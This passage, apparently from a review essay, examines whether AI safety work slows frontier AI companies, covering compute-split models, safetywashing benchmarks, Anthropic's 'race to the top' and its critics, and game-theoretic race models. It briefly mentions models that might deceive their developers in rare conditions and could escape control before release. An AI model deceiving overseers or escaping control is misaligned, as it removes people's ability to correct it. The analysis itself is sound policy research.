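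In the main version of the model, safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety receives, not the number of chips. A company that doubles its compute and keeps the same split speeds up its capability research, but learns no more about safety each month. Even if it gave every chip to safety, it would learn only 2.7 times as fast as it does with 5%. The equations therefore already include some of the first view, because money can't replace many months of learning. But they leave out two limits that would make a larger safety budget less useful, a fixed sequence of experiments that the company must finish before it continues and a shortage of researchers to use the extra chips.

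The delay formula is better evidence for this view than the risk figures. It doesn't depend on the chance of catastrophe or on how well safety research works, and for a wide range of exponents, it gives a delay of roughly three to five months for halving the research share. It does depend on chips continuing to accumulate quickly.

### Whether the cost has only moved

Critics can reply that the plan that causes no delay still makes the service worse for customers. Supporters of this view can accept that, because they claim that safety need not slow development, and a company or a government may prefer worse service to a delay.

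But the lost service could eventually slow development too, because customers' payments help buy the next chips. Gan's model contains no prices or revenue, and its stock of chips grows at the same rate whatever the company does. That may be reasonable over 18 months, since Anthropic reports that it buys most of its compute well in advance, under contracts lasting several years. Over a longer period, a company with less revenue would probably buy fewer chips.

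How much revenue the company would lose depends on whether it can raise its prices. Gan cites estimates that a 1% increase in the price of AI models' output reduces the amount people buy by just over 1% in the short run. If the figure were exactly 1%, a company that sold less could raise its prices enough to keep its revenue the same. Customers may respond more strongly once they have had time to find alternatives, so the company would be safer relying on higher prices for a few months than for several years.

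Anthropic says that demand for its compute has usually exceeded supply. Gan infers that the company sells less than customers would buy, because it values research more than the revenue it gives up. If he is right, its managers already choose between customers and research, and they could give up revenue for safety too.

### How much risk would remain

A 51% chance of catastrophe is still enormous. The same scenario gives some support to Amodei's view that companies must slow down as well as spend more on safety. It assumes that a 12-month pause, with the ordinary safety share of 5%, would reduce the risk to 40%, which is lower than the best early plan achieves at the smallest sacrifice in the table. To get the risk below 40% without a delay, customers would have to give up about a third of the value of their service, which would reduce it to 36%.

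A company could also slow down and give safety more resources, and a larger safety budget makes each month of delay more useful. An extra month adds 36% more knowledge when safety gets 14.8% of compute than when it gets 5%. A company that slows down without moving resources to safety therefore wastes part of the time it gains. In the model, at least, the best plans at large budgets combine delay with more safety spending.

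### What counts as safety spending

Much research serves both safety and capability, so a company could meet a minimum share for safety by relabelling its existing work. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very difficult to tell the two apart, since companies know much more about their own projects than regulators do.

The AI Futures Project would make companies publish all the results and code from their safety research by default, with exceptions only where auditors approve them. A company that used compute reserved for safety to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to cheat. The group would start the minimum share of compute for safety at around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability, and raise it once the rule seemed to be producing safety research.

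Publishing the safety research could lead companies to keep their best code and newest methods out of the experiments to stop them from leaking. People would then learn less from the research about the most advanced models. As an alternative, the group suggests keeping the research private and having auditors estimate how much it improves the company's models.

Gan tested what happens when each unit of safety compute also improves capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. Under a fixed rule, with capability research at 50% and safety at 14.5%, this raises the chance of catastrophe only slightly, from 58.0% to 58.7%. The larger loss comes from setting the safety share too low. When safety work also improves the models, customers give up less, so a regulator who knew this could ask for more safety without customers sacrificing more overall. In the cases he tested with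 this rule, a regulator who didn't know this left the risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary.

Outsiders would need much better records to check any of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, and says that outside evaluators working inside Anthropic will monitor such figures. Gan points out that Anthropic first estimated the share going to safety by having staff label one week of work as best they could, and that it normally plans its compute as a single pool rather than by project.

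## The view that safety and speed support each other

Safety work may speed a company up if it brings in customers, makes the model more useful, prevents costly accidents or attracts good researchers. People who think that safety and speed support each other usually have at least one of these effects in mind. A separate argument from economics is that faster progress can itself reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

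### Reliable products

Few businesses will hand important work to an AI agent that deletes files or invents figures. A company that fixes such faults can sell more and spend the revenue on chips for capability research. Safety work then takes some chips or staff away from capability research at first, but the added revenue later replaces them.

Buyers reward only the safety they can see, though. Customers soon notice when an agent breaks their software, but they can't tell whether the same model would deceive its developers in rare conditions. They also have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Suppose a safeguard costs \$10 million and prevents \$4 million of expected harm to customers and \$50 million to everyone else. Society would gain \$44 million overall, but customers would pay at most \$4 million, so the company would lose at least \$6 million by adding it.

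Safeguards against biological weapons protect the public, but customers mostly experience them as refusals. According to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this as a selling point. He was answering a critic and had a reason to stress what Anthropic gives up for safety. Still, if he is right, some buyers prefer the product with weaker safeguards.

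### Models that do what people ask

After the first stage of its training, a language model continues the text it receives. Developers then train it on people's judgements of its answers, which teaches it to follow instructions and can also teach it to refuse dangerous requests. This training makes the model more useful and, in ordinary use, safer.

This overlap makes it hard to tell whether a better score on a safety test reflects safety work or just a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured the overlap for 26 chat models. They combined results from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, using the weighting that best captured the differences between the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark.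 A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and zero means they are unrelated.

Scores on two popular benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers in 80 conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so the alignment benchmarks measured capability about as well as the capability tests did. Training compute predicted the alignment scores almost as well as capability did.

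Scores on some benchmarks outside preference alignment also rose with capability, including ETHICS, which tests models on everyday moral norms, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common falsehoods. But more capable models did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, because they had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Some earlier methods had made models harder to fool without making them much more capable in general. Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which benchmarks would be unrelated to capability, so they recommend that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

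They call it safetywashing when a company presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. For instance, a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher alignment score. The study supports the view that safety and speed go together, but only for some kinds of safety. Even where safety and capability scores rose together, it doesn't show that safety work made the models more capable, since more capable models may have given better answers on the safety tests. The models it covers, such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, are also far behind today's, and the correlations may have changed.

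### Accidents and lost time

Preventing an accident can take less time than recovering from one. A safety check speeds a company up, on average, if

$$\Delta p \times D > d,$$

where $d$ is the number of days the check takes, $D$ is the number of days an accident would cost, and $\Delta p$ is how much the check lowers the chance of an accident. A one-day review that lowers the chance of ruining a 30-day training run from 25% to 5% saves six days, for a net gain of five.

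Longer tests for rarer accidents often fail this condition. A two-week test that lowers the chance of a three-month shutdown from 10% to 2% saves about seven days on average, so it slows the company down by about a week. The shutdown would have to last nearly six months for the test to save as much time as it takes. Companies have paused training after incidents, so the saving is real, but its size depends on how long such pauses last.

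Concern for speed alone gives a company little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Suppose a company plans ten years ahead, and a test would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe that ends its work for good. Removing that risk saves an average of 3.65 days, one-thousandth of ten years. A company that cared only about speed would delay its work by less than four days to run the test, even if the catastrophe were human extinction. It would accept even less delay if a government responded to accidents by restricting every developer, because its rivals would then be slowed too.

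### The race to the top

Amodei argues that a careful company can make its rivals safer, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". In November 2026 he described three ways it can work. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, which encourages other companies to match those practices. Detailed public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the industry.

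He gives the most detail about recruiting. He says many of the thousands of people Anthropic has hired came because of some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

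Mowshowitz likes this effect but worries that it could mislead companies. People who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, so its rivals may overestimate how much a practice matters to applicants. A rival may also become interested in a practice without adopting it.

Independent ratings give mixed evidence about whether rivals are improving. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranks OpenAI first in assessing risks because it uses a broader set of tests and more outside testing. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place overall, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Anthropic came first overall with only a C+, and that xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

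The ratings can't show whether Anthropic's example caused the improvements, because new laws and public pressure could have had the same effect. The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. The index's reviewers listed military work as a growing risk of harm, though some people see it as compatible with safety.

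A reputation for safety can also hurt a company's business. In his October post, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. For example, the company had its Mythos-class models in February but didn't release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. In the filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic also warned investors of a political backlash against its position on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

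The nine decisions are evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices for safety, but they weaken the claim that the benefits of safety to a company make up for the losses. If the Mythos delay had won the company more customers and staff than it lost, Amodei could hardly have called it a sacrifice. However, the delay may not have slowed Anthropic, because the company already had the models and could use them in its own research while customers waited.

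### Critics of the race to the top

Amodei says the race to the top works best for the leading company, although he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic's strategy encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He considers this a bad trade because, in his view, Anthropic's safety standards are too low and a company in second place could still set an example. Amodei agrees that it could, though less powerfully.

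In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". It says the company uses its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

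The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week. People with such different views are unlikely to share one reason for signing, so the number is better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of how much the company accelerates AI.

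The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement with three more specific charges, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘Not a safe AI company’*:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

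The February change is the most direct evidence against the race to the top. The Next Web reports that Anthropic weakened its safety pledge to keep pace with competitors, so in this case competition lowered its standards. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes how this could become a cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further.

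The critic Amodei answered in October was Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces Calvin's list of nine concerns about Anthropic's actions. They include deals for \$500 billion of compute, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and an in-house team to design chips. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow down. He defended the February change as necessary for flexibility and conceded that Anthropic could have handled some other items better. His reply on compute only partly answers the critics, who object to a leading AI company's ordinary business because it includes making AI better at building AI.

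An Anthropic spokesperson gave critics a more general answer in Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, saying the company wants to prove that caution is compatible with commercial success and to get its rivals to compete over safety. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, thinks a company with these beliefs has a further duty. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, which he posted as So8res (2026), he says he isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice.

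Staff can leave a company over safety as well as join because of it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. Fortune (2026) reports that he said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Both claims could be true, since a company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still put winning first.

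Recruiting can also work against the strategy's purpose. Someone who joins Anthropic because of its reputation for safety may end up doing capability research, and even a safety researcher can free colleagues to do more of it. Amodei claims that the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic. Testing this would require knowing how fast and how carefully other companies would have worked in Anthropic's absence, which recruiting stories don't show.

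### Whether speed itself lowers risk

If the present is dangerous, staying in it longer is dangerous too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this idea to argue that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. In their basic model, each level of technology $A$ carries a hazard $\delta(A)$ for every year the world spends there. The total hazard is

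$$H = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves the total hazard.

Suppose the world faces a hazard of 1% a year for 20 years, after which technology makes it safe. The cumulative hazard $H$ is 0.2, and the chance of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-0.2}$, or 18%. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 10 years and the chance falls to 9.5%. If progress stops, the hazard stays at 1% a year, so the chance reaches 63% after a century and keeps rising towards 100%.

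The argument depends on the world eventually becoming safer, and quickly enough for the total hazard to stay finite. Otherwise, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. The basic model leaves out the danger of each step up in technology, which Gan's model includes. The table adds that danger to the 20-year example, with a total hazard of 0.1 at normal speed.

| Speed of progress | Chance of catastrophe if only time is dangerous | If each advance adds the same danger at any speed | If faster advances are more dangerous |
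|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 39% | 36% |
| Normal | 18% | 26% | 26% |
| Double | 9.5% | 18% | 26% |
| Four times | 4.9% | 14% | 36% |

In the last column, the danger from the advances doubles when the speed doubles. The safest speed is then about 1.4 times normal, and going much faster is as bad as going much slower. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage on this case from the newer version of the paper. Faster growth raises the danger from advances if that danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. The safest rate of growth may then be finite, but it remains above zero as long as standing still carries any risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in that version's abstract that the safest rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is an argument against stopping for ever, but it doesn't show that AI companies are now going too slowly.

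The case for speed also depends on how dangerous the world would be without more advanced AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of natural disasters causing human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year, so almost all of the reason to hurry must come from dangers that people have created, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If those dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, and advanced AI would remove them at once, a one-year delay improves humanity's chance of survival whenever it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

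A second part of their argument is that richer societies can afford more safety. In one version of the model, a society with technology $A$ consumes a fraction $x$ of what it could, and the hazard is proportional to $A^{\alpha}x^{\beta}$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, doubling technology without changing policy doubles the hazard. But the society could keep the hazard at its original level by consuming 29% less than it would under the old policy, which is still 41% more than it consumed before. If it gave up the whole gain in consumption, the hazard would halve. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a sensible planner eventually chooses more safety, and the hazard rises at first and then falls.

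This requires a planner who can limit dangerous technology, and an AI company that fears its rivals is not in that position. The aversion to risk that makes rich people value safety can also make them refuse to gamble on a dangerous technology at all. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which advanced AI raises the risk of extinction as consumption grows. When people are strongly averse to risk, the model's planner tolerates very little danger, however much AI speeds up growth.

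For AI, the most important limit of the basic result is that it holds only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by $(1+t)^{-2}$. The second factor represents protective policies and tools that improve over time, regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Speeding up capability alone is therefore very dangerous if safety work needs calendar time, as Amodei argues it does.

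Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much delay could help when a company uses it for safety research. In one plan, the company gives all its compute to safety first, then starts the full-speed development path later. Its compute quadruples in a year, so if it starts a year late, research that would have taken half its compute takes only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. Customers would get no service for two years. The chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in Gan's main scenario, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to meet his limits on monthly hazard and delay. The extra months add danger, but in this scenario doing safety research first reduces the risk by much more, provided that the research is productive enough.

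## The view that competition makes the choice for each firm

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

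People who hold this view distinguish between a firm's choice and an industry's, because safety work might set an industry back only a little but badly hurt a firm that takes it on alone. If every firm spends an extra month on testing, they all lose a month and keep their relative positions, but if only one does, it falls a month behind the others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies that delay a release for more tests risk losing market share to less cautious competitors, and countries can face similar pressure.

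Most of the case for this view comes from mathematical models of races. Researchers look for an equilibrium in these models, a set of choices in which no firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

### Two firms in a race

Many later authors cite the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and $\mu$, and each chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. The payoffs are:

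- 1 for a team that builds a working AI;
- $1-e$ for a team whose rival builds one, where $e$ is the teams' enmity, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster);
- 0 for every team after a disaster.

Suppose two firms have $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety, there is never a disaster, and each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one firm lowers its safety to 0.82 while the other stays at 1, the less safe firm wins about two thirds of the time. Its expected payoff rises to 0.54, and the other firm's falls to 0.34.

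The careful firm has the same incentive to cut safety, and the two stop cutting only when safety reaches 0.5. Cutting another 0.01 would then raise a firm's chance of winning by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.5 on average, so the firm would gain 0.005. But its AI would also be 0.01 less likely to work in the half of cases where it wins anyway, so it would lose 0.005. These cancel, so neither firm wants to change. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each firm expects 0.25, half of what it would get if both were completely safe.

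With $n$ teams, the equilibrium is

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two firms had an enmity of 0.5, they would choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

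| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, $\mu = 1$ | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, $\mu = 1$ | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, $\mu = 2$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, $\mu = 2$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If it is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level above 0.3, the second team can overtake it by taking more risk.

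### How many firms are racing

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Spending on safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

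In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. They race because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Suppose a firm expects to lose 10 if a rival builds AGI, but only 2 if it builds AGI itself, because the prize makes up for some of the danger. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but it is better off racing if its rivals will build it anyway. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm in this position may sincerely want regulation, since common rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

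*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the stronger claim that firms will race however large the shared catastrophe is. The usual theory of investment predicts the opposite, because waiting becomes more valuable when mistakes do more damage. But if a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not the firm joins the race, its size makes no difference. Adding 1,000 to both losses in the example gives 1,010 and 1,002, and the firm still gains 8 by racing. However, if joining the race makes the catastrophe even one percentage point more likely, it adds about 10 to the firm's expected loss, which outweighs the gain of 8, so the firm should stay out. Large dangers therefore fail to deter a firm only if it thinks staying out would hardly reduce them.

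In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, because each firm spends some of the increase on speed. The extra resources reduce the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical number and increase it when there are more. One possible explanation is that they change what each firm has to lose. Suppose AGI is ten years away and its arrival would be worth 10 to the average firm. If the firm discounts the future by 5% a year, its place in the race is worth about 6.1 today. If extra resources bring AGI within five years, its place is worth 7.8, so it has more reason to be careful. But if AGI's arrival would cost the average firm 10, the same change lowers the value of its place from −6.1 to −7.8. The firm then has more reason to gamble on winning, because its prospects are worse if it doesn't.

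Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. That advice depends on extra rivals making a race more dangerous, which is not true in every model. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studied players whose activity threatens them all if it passes an unknown limit. In that model, the danger comes from having at least two players, and adding more makes them less reckless.

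In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams can also reduce the risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than safety. With $\mu = 10$ and an enmity of 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. The argument for keeping out a third or fourth firm is therefore weaker than the argument that any rivalry is dangerous.

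### Racing compared with a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the difference between a firm's choice and an industry's. He places three firms in the scenario he used to study compute budgets, where development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Each firm chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, one firm wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value. A firm that finishes a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three finish together.

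A firm will accept another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by enough. In a race between $N$ firms, the reduction must be at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $r$ is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves a firm's odds of winning the prize (0.075), and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). With three firms, each counts only a third of the danger it adds, so the first part is $Nr$ instead of $r$. The two parts are then 0.75% and 7.5%, or about 8.3% in total. Under a common rule, nobody gets a head start and the firms count all of the danger, so a month of delay is worth accepting if it reduces the hazard by just 0.25%.

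| | Compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three firms racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three firms, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two firms racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four firms racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The 18-month figure is an assumption, because Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing firms would put 50% of their compute into capability research. The model therefore can't show how strongly real firms feel the pressure to race. The 69-month figure is a result of the model, but it isn't a recommendation, because it maximises the firms' own expected payoff and leaves out customers, who would wait almost six years while research received less than a thousandth of the compute. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe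 instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, an improvement of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Gan also tested what happens if a regulator makes every firm spend more on safety but doesn't limit speed. With 25% of compute going to safety, the chance of catastrophe in the race falls from 75% to 53.6%. The firms respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which leaves none for customers. This is another case of risk compensation, and it cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit, since the risk would have been about 46% if the firms had kept capability research at 50%.

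Under a common rule on speed, devoting the same 25% to safety gives a 4.1% chance of catastrophe. But the rule already lowers the risk to 5.8% when only 5% goes to safety, so almost all of the difference between 53.6% and 4.1% comes from slower development.

One firm's restraint helps much less than a common rule. If a single firm cuts its research to the common-rule level, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement under the common rule. By Gan's formula for the contest, the careful firm's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred. The firm would give up a great deal to make the others somewhat safer, and most of the firms' value would still be at risk.

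Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn are more hopeful about leading by example. UChicago Harris reports that in their model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave them all better off. In Gan's model, when one firm slows slightly in an otherwise equal race, the others also slow down if the prize is large compared with what each firm gets anyway, and speed up if it is small.

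In Gan's model, the race disappears if every firm publishes its capability findings immediately. No firm can then get ahead, and each firm fully shares the danger that its research adds to, so the firms slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan notes that real open-source releases come late and leave some research private. Such releases would also reach foreign competitors, which his model leaves out.

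### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
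4. an independent committee of its board that oversees the results.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though according to its text, it may later make sense to turn the steps into law. It does not address how fast companies may develop AI.

Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each firm still gains just as much from getting ahead. It could reduce risk by making firms put more effort into safety, but in his model even a fivefold increase in safety compute leaves the racing risk above 50%. Making the four steps compulsory wouldn't slow the race, since each firm would still choose its own speed. A voluntary promise to go slower wouldn't last, because every firm would gain by breaking it.

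This reading follows from the model's assumptions, and Gan has no evidence about how companies have behaved since they signed. He also says the model can't be used to judge how well the audits work. An auditor who found a dangerous fault might persuade a company to pause, a possibility Gan's equations leave out.

A common rule on speed would raise legal problems that the accord partly avoids. Competitors who agree to limit their research may break competition law, and Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings to set safety standards may raise legal concerns. He thinks regulators should treat agreements about the pace of research differently from those about prices or output, but he doesn't claim to have shown that an exemption would be harmless.

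### When firms can restrain themselves

In the models so far, firms choose once and can't respond to what their rivals do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change their speed at any time, to anything from 0 to 1. Safety improves at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no risk unless the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, in which case a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits.

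A firm's profit rises at rate $\alpha$ with its own progress and falls at the smaller rate $\beta$ with its rival's. In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant $\lambda$ at every level of capability beyond safety. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs.

- If $\lambda$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race. This cutoff is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets when both race instead of keeping pace with safety, and it outweighs the danger.
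- If $\lambda$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, permanent racing is not an equilibrium. This cutoff is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down while its rival races. The danger is now so great that a leading firm would slow down for a time even if its rival never did.
- If $\lambda$ is between the two, the firms may either race or pace themselves.

In the middle range, both firms would rather keep pace with safety, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. With the same firms, technology and danger, whether both race or both keep pace with safety depends only on what each expects the other to do. So competition doesn't settle the choice by itself. Each firm's threat to race forever if the other breaks away can be enough to keep both at the pace of safety.

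The threat is weaker when firms can hide their progress. In another version of the model, a rival sees a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that cheats can build a lead during the delay, and a longer delay allows a larger lead.

Suppose that, at full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 100% a year and lowers its rival's at 80%. Safety moves at half the maximum speed, and firms discount the future at 30% a year. The two cutoffs are then hazards of 0.1 and 0.5 a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that, at a hazard of 0.12, restraint lasts only if firms can hide new models for no more than about three months. The limit is about seven months at 0.15 and 14 months at 0.2. Above 0.5, restraint can last whatever the delay. These values are illustrative, but real delays are long enough to matter. Anthropic had its Mythos-class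 models for about four months before their general release.

This version also leaves out the risk from models that the firm has not deployed. A real company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and could lose control of the model before releasing it.

*Racing to Ruin* uses a simpler model, in which a firm that stops can never restart. Two rational firms that see each other stop immediately will stop exactly where a monopolist would if each advance raises a firm's profit by the same percentage however advanced its rival is. Competition then adds no danger. If profits work differently, the firms may go further than a monopolist, but only up to a definite limit.

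If news of a stop travels slowly enough, however, both firms may race until disaster strikes. The same can happen when a firm suspects that its rival would never stop. When trust is low, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh found that when trust is moderate, improving detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop early, then restore it once detection is fast enough.

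These results don't contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, since the firms learn different things. In the earlier model, they learn who is ahead before making a single choice, so they can tell when cutting safety would be to their advantage. Here they learn whether a rival has kept its side of a bargain, and can punish it if it hasn't. The White House Accord could help firms learn this if its auditors told competitors what each company had built, but it doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

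### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple version of the race. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

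The winner, or both players after a tie, might then lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was proportional to how often the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose it, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even at 90%, players had a strong incentive to take a little risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 99 points, despite a 10% chance of losing everything, while the other gets fewer than nine.

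The main analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference. They also predicted that people who liked risk more would choose Unsafe more often, and this prediction failed too. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, by about a third of a standard deviation. One figure caption gives the opposite direction for this difference, but the results tables support the direction reported here.

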